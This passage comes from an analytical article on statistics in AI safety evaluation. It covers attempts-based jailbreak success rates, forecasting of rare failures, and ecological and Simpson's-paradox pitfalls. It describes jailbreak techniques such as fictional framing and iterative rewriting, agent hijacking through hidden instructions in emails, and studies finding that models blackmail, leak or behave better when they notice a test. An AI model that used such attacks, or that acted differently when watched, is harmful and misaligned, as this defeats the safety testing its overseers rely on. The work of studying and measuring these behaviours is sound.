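In a separate comparison, they sent 160 prompts from a large study of jailbreaks to Llama 2 7B unchanged, 50 times each, with very random sampling. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were different, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that plain repetition achieves much of what elaborate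 attacks are credited with. Some of the prompts were innocuous, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions, and answering them isn't a failure. The 83% is therefore a poor measure of danger, though it is still a useful baseline for judging attacks.

Which of two attacks ranks higher can depend on how many attempts each one gets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B, another small open-weight model, with 50 harmful requests. One attack places the request inside a fictional story, and the other rewrites it repeatedly.

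| Method | Original arrangement | Revised arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional story | 32% (one response) | 66% (five responses) |
| Rewriting | 64% (five searches, up to 25 responses) | 16% (one search, up to five responses) |

Rewriting leads by 32 percentage points under the original arrangement and trails by 50 under the revised one. The change in the number of responses can't explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting method also lost four of its five starting points, and each rewrite builds on the one before. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this. They ran the experiment once and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. The result still shows that "rewriting is the stronger attack" is incomplete without a number of attempts.

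Their other experiment shows that the any-success rate itself can depend heavily on the judge. They sent the 50 requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B at a common default setting. With one response per request, three judges found no successes. With 100 responses per request, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted 100% of the requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a language model with more detailed criteria counted 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Some of the responses that contained no refusal were incoherent.

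A judge's errors also add up over attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses, and its errors are independent, the model will appear to have failed on 63% of goals after 100 attempts at each, even if it never fails. An evaluator who reports an any-success rate should therefore have people check the flagged responses. This needn't take long, since they can stop checking a goal's responses once they confirm one failure.

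### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Testers can send a few thousand prompts, while a popular model receives billions, so a prompt that causes trouble may be too rare to appear in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set, using only the most failure-prone prompts in a small one.

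They start by estimating each prompt's own chance of drawing the unwanted behaviour. This is much more informative than a pass or fail, since two prompts that both drew refusals might have chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion. Sampling would take far too long to find such small chances, so in most of their experiments they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word. The forecast then takes four steps:

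1. Convert each chance $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each of them note the fraction $S$ of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\log S = a\psi + b$.
4. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, extend the line to $S = 1/n$, read off the score and convert it back into a chance.

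The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the far tail takes one of a few standard shapes, and a straight line describes one of them.

Suppose that in a test with 1,000 prompts, the tenth-worst has a chance of one in a million, or $10^{-6}$, and the worst has a chance of $10^{-4}$. Going from the worst 1% of prompts to the worst 0.1% has shrunk the exponent by a third. If the pattern continues, every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks it by another third, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast is a chance of roughly 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. (With real data the ten points scatter around the line, so the fit uses all of them.)

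Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts, not just the worst ten, did so 72% of the time. Typical prompts are apparently of little use for predicting the extreme ones.

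They also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ different prompts draws the behaviour when each is sent once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the any-success formula with a different $p$ for each attempt. They found that the probability of at least one success can be high even when no single prompt has a high chance of succeeding, because many tiny chances add up.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and forecasts outside it could be off by far more. Each forecast also depends on ten prompts, so another test set might give a different line. The largest sets in the main experiments had about 100,000 prompts, so forecasts for billions remain untested. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which is its most serious limit for the security view. It can forecast what happens when more people ask in the same ways, but not when an attacker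 studies the refusals and changes approach.

### Rates per attempt and per scenario

Some developers now publish both kinds of rate for the same test. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 does this for hijacking attacks on coding agents. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of a successor in November.) An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier models, and later built a stronger version of it. The results below come from tests without Anthropic's additional detectors for hidden instructions. "Thinking" means the model reasons before it answers.

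| Model | First attacker: attempts | First attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% | 4 of 40 | 40.30% | 40 of 40 |

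Opus 5 resisted more than 97% of the first attacker's attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have been expected to succeed in practically all of them, so the failures were concentrated in some scenarios, which is consistent with Jensen's inequality. Either rate alone would give a reader a badly incomplete idea of how safe the model was.

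The 56.87% rate for Fable 5.1 describes the combined system that Anthropic tested, which is what a customer would use, but it is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 alone. When a request triggers Anthropic's cybersecurity filter, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, including every successful attack. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

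The success rate per attempt can also fall while the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rises. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the first attacker succeeded on 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, and on 0.41% once the detectors for hidden instructions were running. Successes fell from about 36 to 33, but they were spread across 11 scenarios instead of 8. With so few successes, this may well be chance, but one could report the same data as 9% fewer successful attacks or as 38% more scenarios lost.

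When Opus 5 controlled a computer through its screen, the July card gives a failure rate of 0.54% of attempts in only one of 14 scenarios. All 15 or so successes came from that scenario, where the attacker's chance was about 7.5% per try. A developer who saw only the 0.54% would never learn of this weak scenario. (These July figures are all for models with thinking on. Gray Swan later found that runs labelled as having no thinking had in fact used it, and the September card corrects this.)

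If a developer publishes only the success rate per attack or only the share of environments where at least one attack succeeded, readers can't calculate the other. Anthropic's account of its defences for browser agents describes giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, but reports only the share of attacks that succeeded, which was 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the expected share of environments with at least one successful attack could have been anywhere from 1.4% to 76%.

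### How many attempts to allow

As the number of attempts $K$ grows, the chance of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^K$, approaches 100% for every per-attempt success rate $p$ above zero. A test with enough attempts therefore only distinguishes systems that can fail from systems that can't, and at present there may be no systems that can't. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. If the model is the unit and one success counts as failure, all 13 fail and the result doesn't help anyone choose between them, even though the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded.

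Gray Swan's stronger attacker has the same effect when results are counted by scenario. It succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against both Opus 5 with thinking and Sonnet 5 without thinking, although one model failed on 91% of attempts and the other on 40%. Both are unsafe against this attacker, as defenders of the any-success rate can point out, but someone choosing between them still needs the rate per attempt, or the any-success rate over fewer attempts.

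Nguyen and colleagues recommend a curve that shows the share of goals lost after each number of attempts. Anthropic's cards come close to this for another Gray Swan benchmark by reporting results at one, 10 and 15 attempts. In September the rates were 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% for Opus 5. Such results can sometimes be compared even when the numbers of attempts differ. On the July version of the benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Sol did worse despite facing fewer attempts, so Opus 5 was more robust on this benchmark.

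How far along the curve to look depends on the attacker. Anthropic calls its tests with 200 attempts deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are facing and risk detection each time they try. Detection can matter a great deal. If each failed attempt has a chance $d$ of getting the attacker blocked for good, the chance of ever succeeding, with no limit on attempts, is

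$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

With $p$ at 1% and $d$ at 10%, the result is about 9%, whereas the simple formula gives 100%. A blocked attacker may be able to open a new account, which would weaken this defence.

Hidden instructions also let an attacker make many attempts without returning to the same victim. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If the email works either on every agent or on none, there is a 0.1% chance of a thousand incidents at once. Each user's risk from that email is 0.1% in both cases. A security team deciding whether to expect an incident needs the any-success rate, while a user deciding whether to let an agent read their email needs the one-attempt rate.

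## Do patterns across models or categories hold within them? The ecological fallacy

Evaluators who average results by model or category may find that more capable models fail less often, or that the categories with the most warnings also have the most failures. If the unit of analysis is the whole model, such a pattern is a result in itself. If the unit is the single interaction, evaluators also need to know whether the pattern holds from one response to the next, which the averages can't show. A developer who assumes that a pattern across models also holds within its own model may change that model in the wrong direction.

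### Illiteracy in the 1930 census

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed how much patterns across groups can differ from patterns among individuals. He used 1930 US census figures for 97 million people aged ten or over. A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two quantities move together.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Nine regions | States | Persons |
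|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being born abroad | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

Across the nine regions, the share of Black residents correlated almost perfectly with the illiteracy rate. Among individuals, the correlation was also positive but much weaker. About 16% of Black Americans and 3% of white Americans were illiterate, so most people in both groups could read.

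For people born abroad, even the direction changes. About 10% of them were illiterate, against 3% of those born in the United States. Yet regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native population was more literate. (In 2011, Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong data for the states. The corrected figure is −0.46 instead of −0.526, which leaves the reversal in place.)

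Robinson explained that a region's totals give the number of immigrants and the number of illiterate people, but not the number of people who are both, so many different individual correlations are compatible with the same totals. Sociologists had nevertheless used regional figures to study voting, crime and birth rates, usually because they had no data on individuals. Readers of safety evaluations often have only aggregate figures too.

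The error got its name in 1958, when the sociologist Hanan Selvin called it the "ecological fallacy" in an article on Émile Durkheim's study of suicide. Durkheim had found higher suicide rates in mainly Protestant areas than in mainly Catholic ones. That doesn't show that Protestants were more likely to kill themselves, since Catholics living in the Protestant areas could have accounted for the difference.

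### Splitting a correlation

Robinson also gave the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two measurements of each response, such as whether it contains a warning and whether it is a failure. The responses are grouped, for example by model.

1. A response's distance from the overall average of $X$ is its group's distance from the overall average plus its own distance from the group's average. The same is true of $Y$.
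2. Multiply the two distances for each response and average over all responses. The mixed terms cancel, because distances from a group's own average add up to zero within the group. What remains is one part from the group averages and one part from differences within groups.
3. Divide by the overall standard deviations of $X$ and $Y$ to turn these parts into correlations:

$$r = \eta_X\,\eta_Y\,r_b + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w$$

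Here $r$ is the correlation over all responses, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the group averages, weighted by group size. The within-group correlation, $r_w$, uses each response's differences from its group's averages. The terms $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ are the shares of the variance in $X$ and $Y$ that lie between groups.

If all the models have similar failure rates, $\eta_Y$ is small, and even a perfect correlation between model averages adds little to the correlation across responses. This is usually the case when failures are rare.

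### Three models that add warnings

In an invented test, models D, E and F each give 100 responses, and some of the responses carry a warning.

| Model | Warned responses | Failures | Failures among warned | Failures among unwarned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20 | 10 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| E | 50 | 20 | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| F | 80 | 30 | 20 of 80 (25%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
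| All | 150 | 60 | 25 of 150 (16.7%) | 35 of 150 (23.3%) |

Across the three models, the correlation between warnings and failures is +1, since every 30 extra warnings come with 10 extra failures. But within each model, warned responses fail less often than unwarned ones. Over all 300 responses, the correlation is about −0.08.

Differences between models make up 24% of the variance in warnings but only 4% of the variance in failures. The between-model part of the identity is therefore 0.49 × 0.20 × 1, or 0.10. The within-model correlation is −0.21, so the within-model part is 0.87 × 0.98 × −0.21, or −0.18. The two parts add up to the overall correlation of −0.08.

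This pattern could easily arise if Model F is more likely to answer risky requests, and so both warns and fails more, while within each model a warning is a sign that the model has detected the risk. A developer who saw only the averages might train its model to stop adding warnings, and so might lose a behavior that goes with safer answers.

If the developers had published only each model's numbers of warnings and failures, readers could still work out limits on how many failures carried warnings. Of model F's 100 responses, 80 carried warnings and 30 failed, so at least 10 must have done both. Across the three models, the number of warned failures could be anywhere from 10 to 60, so the correlation over all responses could be anywhere from −0.33 to +0.50. The published totals would be consistent both with no warned response failing in model D and with every failure carrying a warning.

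*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) reports a similar reversal in real data. It tests whether a measure of how similarly a model represents two African languages predicts how well a skill learned in one carries over to the other. For recognizing names in text, the correlation was positive in all three models (0.37, 0.51 and 0.60, with 132 language pairs each), but pooling the 396 results gave −0.18. The pooled correlation was negative because one model, AfriBERTa, had by far the highest average on the similarity measure and the worst average performance. Someone who used the pooled figure to choose a training language would have chosen badly.

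### Capability and safety across models

Several prominent claims about AI safety rest on correlations across models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks into one capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. Rank correlation compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a test of how well models hold conversations, which is higher than the average of about 0.68 between pairs of capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that many supposed safety benchmarks mainly measure capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

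This is a good argument about what the benchmarks can distinguish, because they are used to compare models. It is weaker evidence about what will happen when one developer makes its next model more capable. The chat models in the study ranged widely in size, from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B. A relationship that holds across such a wide range can disappear among the few leading models that a company would consider buying.

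*LPS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar positive correlation for agents that operate computers over long tasks. Its comparison excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. If weaker and stronger models fail on different tasks, the remaining runs compare them on different sets of tasks.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor to *Safetywashing*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, and benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to agree more than benchmarks for the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. A correlation between "safety" and anything else can therefore depend on which safety benchmark the researcher picks and how it is scored.

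Desai and colleagues also analyzed results for individual test items to see whether one underlying ability per model predicted its answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate abilities did. This uses much more of the data than comparing averages, but each ability is still a single number for a whole model, so the analysis can't show whether two behaviours occur together in the same response.

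In the refusal results, models that refused more harmful requests also had a strong tendency to refuse more harmless ones. This correlation shows only that the tested models mostly differed in how cautious they were overall. It doesn't show that a developer can't improve one refusal rate without worsening the other, because a developer might still be able to train a model to tell the two kinds of request apart.

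*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker relation from the contest in which attackers hijacked agents built on 13 leading models. The correlation between the share of attempts that succeeded against each model and its score on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, was −0.31 (p = 0.3), so more capable models were slightly harder to hijack. If the 13 models count as independent, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, which is compatible with no relation or a fairly strong negative one.

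Among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, robustness rose with capability. Attacks succeeded on 1.3% of attempts against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. But three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and Haiku ran with thinking on while the other two ran with it off. Participants also chose which models to attack, so the effort was uneven, although Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate.

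Differences between models explain little of the variation in the outcomes of single attempts in this contest. The models' success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the overall rate was about 3.2%, so less than 5% of the variance in single outcomes can lie between models. Even a trait that tracked the models' success rates perfectly could have a correlation of at most about 0.22 with success across all attempts.

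Patterns across types of agent had exceptions too. Overall, attacks succeeded on 4.8% of attempts against agents that use software tools and 3.1% against agents that work through a screen. The order was reversed for Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.9% for tools and 16.2% for screens) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.6% and 1.1%). Someone deploying either model who relied on the average would wrongly treat screen use as the safer option.

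A model's capability score is the same for all of its responses, so it can't correlate with anything within that model. The relation can be tested at the next level up, among models from the same developer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models behaved worse, with a rank correlation between capability and safety of −0.44 across 21 models, but only −0.16 after 19 more were added. The correlation averaged −0.14 within six developers that had at least four models each. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation with capability was +0.34 across all models and averaged +0.26 within developers.

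On average, the correlations at the two levels were fairly similar here. But the correlations within developers were positive for some developers and negative for others, so the overall correlation doesn't reliably indicate whether a particular developer's more capable model is also its safer one. With so few models per developer, chance probably explains some of the variation.

### Noticing a test

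Reasoning models sometimes write that a prompt looks like a test. If they behave better when they notice they are being tested, safety tests will make them look safer than they are in use. Researchers have studied this "evaluation awareness" both by comparing models and by looking at single responses, so it is one of the best cases for checking whether a pattern across models also holds within them.

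In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured two signs of this awareness in six open-weight models. One is an internal signal that a simple classifier reads from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The other is awareness voiced in the output, which a second model scores from 0 to 3. The averages of the two roughly agree. All six models have the internal signal and voice some awareness, and both signs grew stronger in the Olmo models after fine-tuning on example responses.

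The agreement almost disappears for single prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, the rank correlation between the two signs stayed below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six models, it was lower than the correlation for a random direction in the activations. So knowing that a model has the internal signal doesn't help much to predict when it will mention a test.

The correlations are low partly because the models' responses so rarely score above zero. Nemotron3-49B scored zero on 99.8% of its responses. If each response counts once, its scores can't have a rank correlation above about 0.07 with any continuous measure, however good the measure is. Olmo3-32B scored above zero on 6.1% of responses, which allows a correlation of up to about 0.41, so its low correlation is better evidence of a real mismatch.

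*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of awareness and related behaviour across 37 models. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. The correlation between detecting evaluations and resisting requests with a harmful framing was −0.79, and adjusting for model size barely changed it. Taken at face value, this means that models that are better at detecting evaluations are less safe. Because the correlation compares models, it doesn't show that a given model is less safe on the prompts it recognizes as tests.

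Experiments on single models have tended to find the opposite. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested and less when researchers added it. Bharadwaj describes work by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that found that voiced awareness inflates measured safety. The size of the effect is disputed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that inserting or deleting sentences about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models had little effect on behaviour, according to *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026).

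An experiment by Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, suggests how these findings could be consistent. They looked for neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote that it was being tested, then held 5,000 of them at their usual values. The models almost stopped mentioning tests. One of them, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, and this drop appeared even among responses that didn't mention a test.

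The loss of text about tests explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. About half came from a part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal directly. A model can therefore both say it is being tested and refuse largely because the same neurons support both behaviors. Deleting the sentences about tests would then affect refusals much less than suppressing the neurons. The mechanism was tested in only one model, so it may not explain the results for others.

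### Redrawing the groups

Correlations between group averages also depend on where the group boundaries are. In Robinson's data, merging the states into nine regions raised the correlation for race from 0.773 to 0.946, although the data on individuals had not changed. Robinson credits Gehlke and Biehl with noticing in 1934 that larger areas tend to give larger correlations. Geographers now treat this effect as one part of the modifiable areal unit problem. The other part is that moving the boundaries can change the result even when the number of groups stays the same.

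The second effect can be extreme. Suppose a model has answered the same number of prompts on each of six topics, and two evaluators sort the topics into three categories.

| Topic | Warned | Failed | First evaluator's category | Second evaluator's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10% | 10% | Crime for profit | Harm to vulnerable people |
| Hacking | 10% | 30% | Online harm | Technical know-how |
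| Drugs | 20% | 20% | Crime for profit | Technical know-how |
| Weapons | 20% | 20% | Physical harm | Threats and violence |
| Harassment | 30% | 10% | Online harm | Threats and violence |
| Self-harm | 30% | 30% | Physical harm | Harm to vulnerable people |

Across the six topics, warnings and failures are uncorrelated. In the first evaluator's categories, the warning and failure rates are both 15%, 20% and 25%, a correlation of +1. In the second evaluator's categories, the same warning rates go with failure rates of 25%, 20% and 15%, a correlation of −1. Both sets of categories look reasonable, and neither evaluator made an arithmetic mistake.

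Real benchmarks also differ in their categories. The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark sorts its prompts into eleven hazards, while the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* uses fifteen categories. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, ignores such labels and groups test items mainly by which models fail them. Saban took 2,664 questions and tasks from six capability benchmarks and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model had failed. Of the resulting clusters, 86.7% contained items from more than one benchmark, and some grouped knowledge questions with programming tasks. A developer looking for the cause of a failure could miss these connections by studying one benchmark at a time.

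However, the new boundaries depend on how much weight the method gives to an item's text relative to the pattern of failures.

| Weight on text | Clusters | Clusters that cross benchmarks | Items left out of any cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 81.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 86.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 78.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 66.7% | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 25.0% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 15 | 40.0% | 45.2% |

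Saban uses a weight of 0.1 and says the choice was based on how well separated the clusters are. A weight of 0.3 scored better on that measure, 0.28 against 0.12, but left many more items unclustered. A repeat run at 0.1 produced 23 clusters instead of 25. The general finding that failures cross benchmark boundaries holds at most weights, but a correlation across the clusters would need checking at several weights.

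If grouping by outcome puts the items that every model fails together, the clusters will also differ greatly in failure rate by design. This tends to strengthen the correlation across clusters between failure rate and anything related to failure, such as prompt length. Such clusters are useful for finding weaknesses, but a researcher who wants to know whether longer prompts fail more often should compare individual prompts.

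### When the model is the right unit

A buyer chooses a model and gets all of its responses. If the buyer knows only how often D, E and F add warnings, they can use the correlation across models to correctly choose D, which fails on 10% of responses. Choosing F because responses with warnings fail less often would be a mistake. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* calls this reverse error, inferring a relation among groups from a relation among individuals, the atomistic fallacy.

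Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about studies that compare areas. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticizes the belief that associations among individuals are always closer to the truth. Some causes act on the whole group. A language model's training data and the developer's safety training, for example, are the same for every response, so their effects can be studied only by comparing models. Dziemian and colleagues think that robustness to hijacking depends more on factors like these than on capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but 8.5% of attack attempts against Gemini succeeded, compared with 4.8% against Kimi.

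Wang and colleagues found that models that scored well on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, also tended to resist jailbreaks (rank correlation +0.72 across 19 models, after adjusting for capability). A buyer might be able to use this relation, but AgentHarm scores are less useful for predicting other kinds of safety. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which can raise the scores of weak models. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, yet when asked to judge records of other agents' behaviour, it recognized only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless.

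As with *Lumen-bench*, the sample size for such a claim is the number of models, which is usually small. Wang and colleagues first found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm scores and recognizing harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

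### Data that would settle a dispute

To find out whether a pattern holds within models, an evaluator needs both measurements for every response, labeled by model and prompt. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* sets the same requirement in health research, where the data should link each person's exposure to their outcome. The evaluator can then calculate $r_b$ and $r_w$ separately and check whether $r_w$ has the same sign in each model. Desai and colleagues have released item-level outputs and scores for their 53 models, so anyone could mark which responses contain a warning and test the relation on real data.

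A relation within a model may still come from differences between prompts. For instance, models may add warnings mainly to requests that are easy for them to handle safely. Sampling each prompt many times helps, because some responses to the same prompt will have a warning and others won't. If responses with a warning still fail less often than responses to the same prompt without one, the difference can't come from the prompts.

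The pattern could come from the judge, though, which may be more lenient towards harmful instructions that begin with a warning. The evaluator can test this by removing the warnings from finished responses and having the judge mark them again. To learn whether a warning changes what the model goes on to write, the evaluator has to start some responses with a warning and others without one, then judge only the text that follows.

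For disputes about whole models, the best experiment compares versions of one model that differ in a single respect. The study Bharadwaj describes came close to this by comparing two Olmo models that shared a base model and training data and differed only in some additional training. A difference between those two is much easier to attribute to training than a correlation across models from a dozen developers.

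## When a pooled comparison reverses: Simpson's paradox

Comparing two models by their overall failure rates usually gives the same answer about which is safer as comparing them category by category. When the answers differ, the counts behind both may be correct, and the disagreement is then about how much each kind of prompt should contribute to the comparison. An overall rate weights each kind of prompt by its share of the data. If the two models received different mixes of prompts, one model can have the lower failure rate in every category but the higher rate overall.

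### Safer on every kind of prompt, worse overall

In an invented test, models A and B each receive 1,000 prompts.

| Prompts | Failures of A | Failures of B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Adversarial | 180 of 900 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |

Model A fails less often than Model B on both adversarial and non-adversarial prompts, but its overall failure rate is almost four times B's. Adversarial prompts are much harder for both models, and they make up 90% of A's test and only 10% of B's. With equal numbers of each kind, A would fail on 10.5% of prompts and B on 16%.

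A smaller imbalance can also reverse the comparison. If a fraction $w$ of the prompts are adversarial, A's overall rate is $1 + 19w$ percent and B's is $2 + 28w$ percent. B's test has $w = 0.1$, so its overall rate is 4.8%. A reaches that rate at $w = 0.2$, so A looks worse whenever more than a fifth of its prompts are adversarial.

A method from demography splits the 13.3-point gap between the overall rates into a part that comes from the models' behaviour and a part that comes from the mix of prompts:

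1. For each kind of prompt, subtract B's failure rate from A's and multiply by the average share of that kind in the two tests. This gives (−1 × 0.5) + (−10 × 0.5) = −5.5 points for behaviour.
2. For each kind, subtract its share in B's test from its share in A's and multiply by the average of the two failure rates. This gives (−0.8 × 1.5) + (0.8 × 25) = 18.8 points for the mix.

The two parts add up to 13.3. Model A's behaviour lowers its rate relative to B's, but the harder prompts raise it by more than three times as much.

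Karl Pearson described such effects in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, but the paradox is named after Edward Simpson, who published a paper on it in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of patients died in Italy than in China, although in every age group the share was larger in China. Old people, who were far more likely to die, made up a larger share of Italy's confirmed cases.

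A reversal can occur only if the kind of prompt is related both to failure and to which model received the prompt. A comparison on a shared benchmark can't reverse this way because both models receive the same prompts. The models' ranges of failure rates must also overlap. A's failure rate on adversarial prompts (20%) is higher than B's on plain ones (2%), so some mixes of prompts make A look worse overall. If A's failure rate in its worst category were lower than B's in its best, A would look better under any mix.

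Even when two models face the same mix of prompts, pooling can change the odds ratio, a statistic many studies report. The odds of failure are the number of failures for each non-failure. Suppose model A fails on 10% of plain prompts and 50% of adversarial ones, model B fails on 50% and 90%, and each model gets equal numbers of both kinds. B's odds of failure are nine times A's on each kind of prompt. Overall, A fails on 30% of prompts and B on 70%, so B's odds are only 5.4 times A's. B does worse either way, but a reader who compares a pooled odds ratio with one adjusted for category could mistake the gap between them for a real difference.

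### How models come to face different prompts

A tester who chooses each prompt based on the last reply will soon give two models different prompts. If a model refuses a plain request, the tester tries a more elaborate one, which a model that complies at once never faces. The better a model is at refusing, the larger the share of hard prompts in its test, which raises its failure rate per message. *STAR* (2024), which presents a red-teaming method with structured instructions, argues that comparisons between red-teaming efforts are more reliable when testers work from similar instructions.

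Comparisons between types of attack have the same problem. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) analyzes attacks on models with several levels of defence. Raw success rates can't show which type of attack works best, because the model, the level and the setup are related both to the type of attack people used and to whether it worked. A crude attack may have a high success rate only because people used it mainly where the defence was weak. The paper therefore uses a causal model to estimate what the success rates would have been if all types of attack had been used under the same conditions. But some types of attack never appear at some levels, and adjustment can't recover their success rates there.

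Prompts written in advance can also differ between models. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* has human ratings for 289 prompts sent to GPT-4 and 961 different prompts sent to GPT-5.1, so it makes no unadjusted comparison between the two models. One of its main results is that the response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of all 1,250 pairs. No response can be less severe than a harmless prompt, so this figure depends on how many of the prompts were harmful. Among harmful prompts alone the figure was 89%, which means that about 68% of all the prompts were harmful. A model that behaved identically on a set with only 50% harmful prompts would score 45%.

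To compare models, the study uses a separate public test in which six models answered the same 600 prompts. For each pair of models, it counts how often each did better on the prompts where their results differed. The share of responses more severe than the prompt ranged from 3.5% to 9.7% across the six models. Differences in prompts can't explain any of that range, but errors by the automated judge might.

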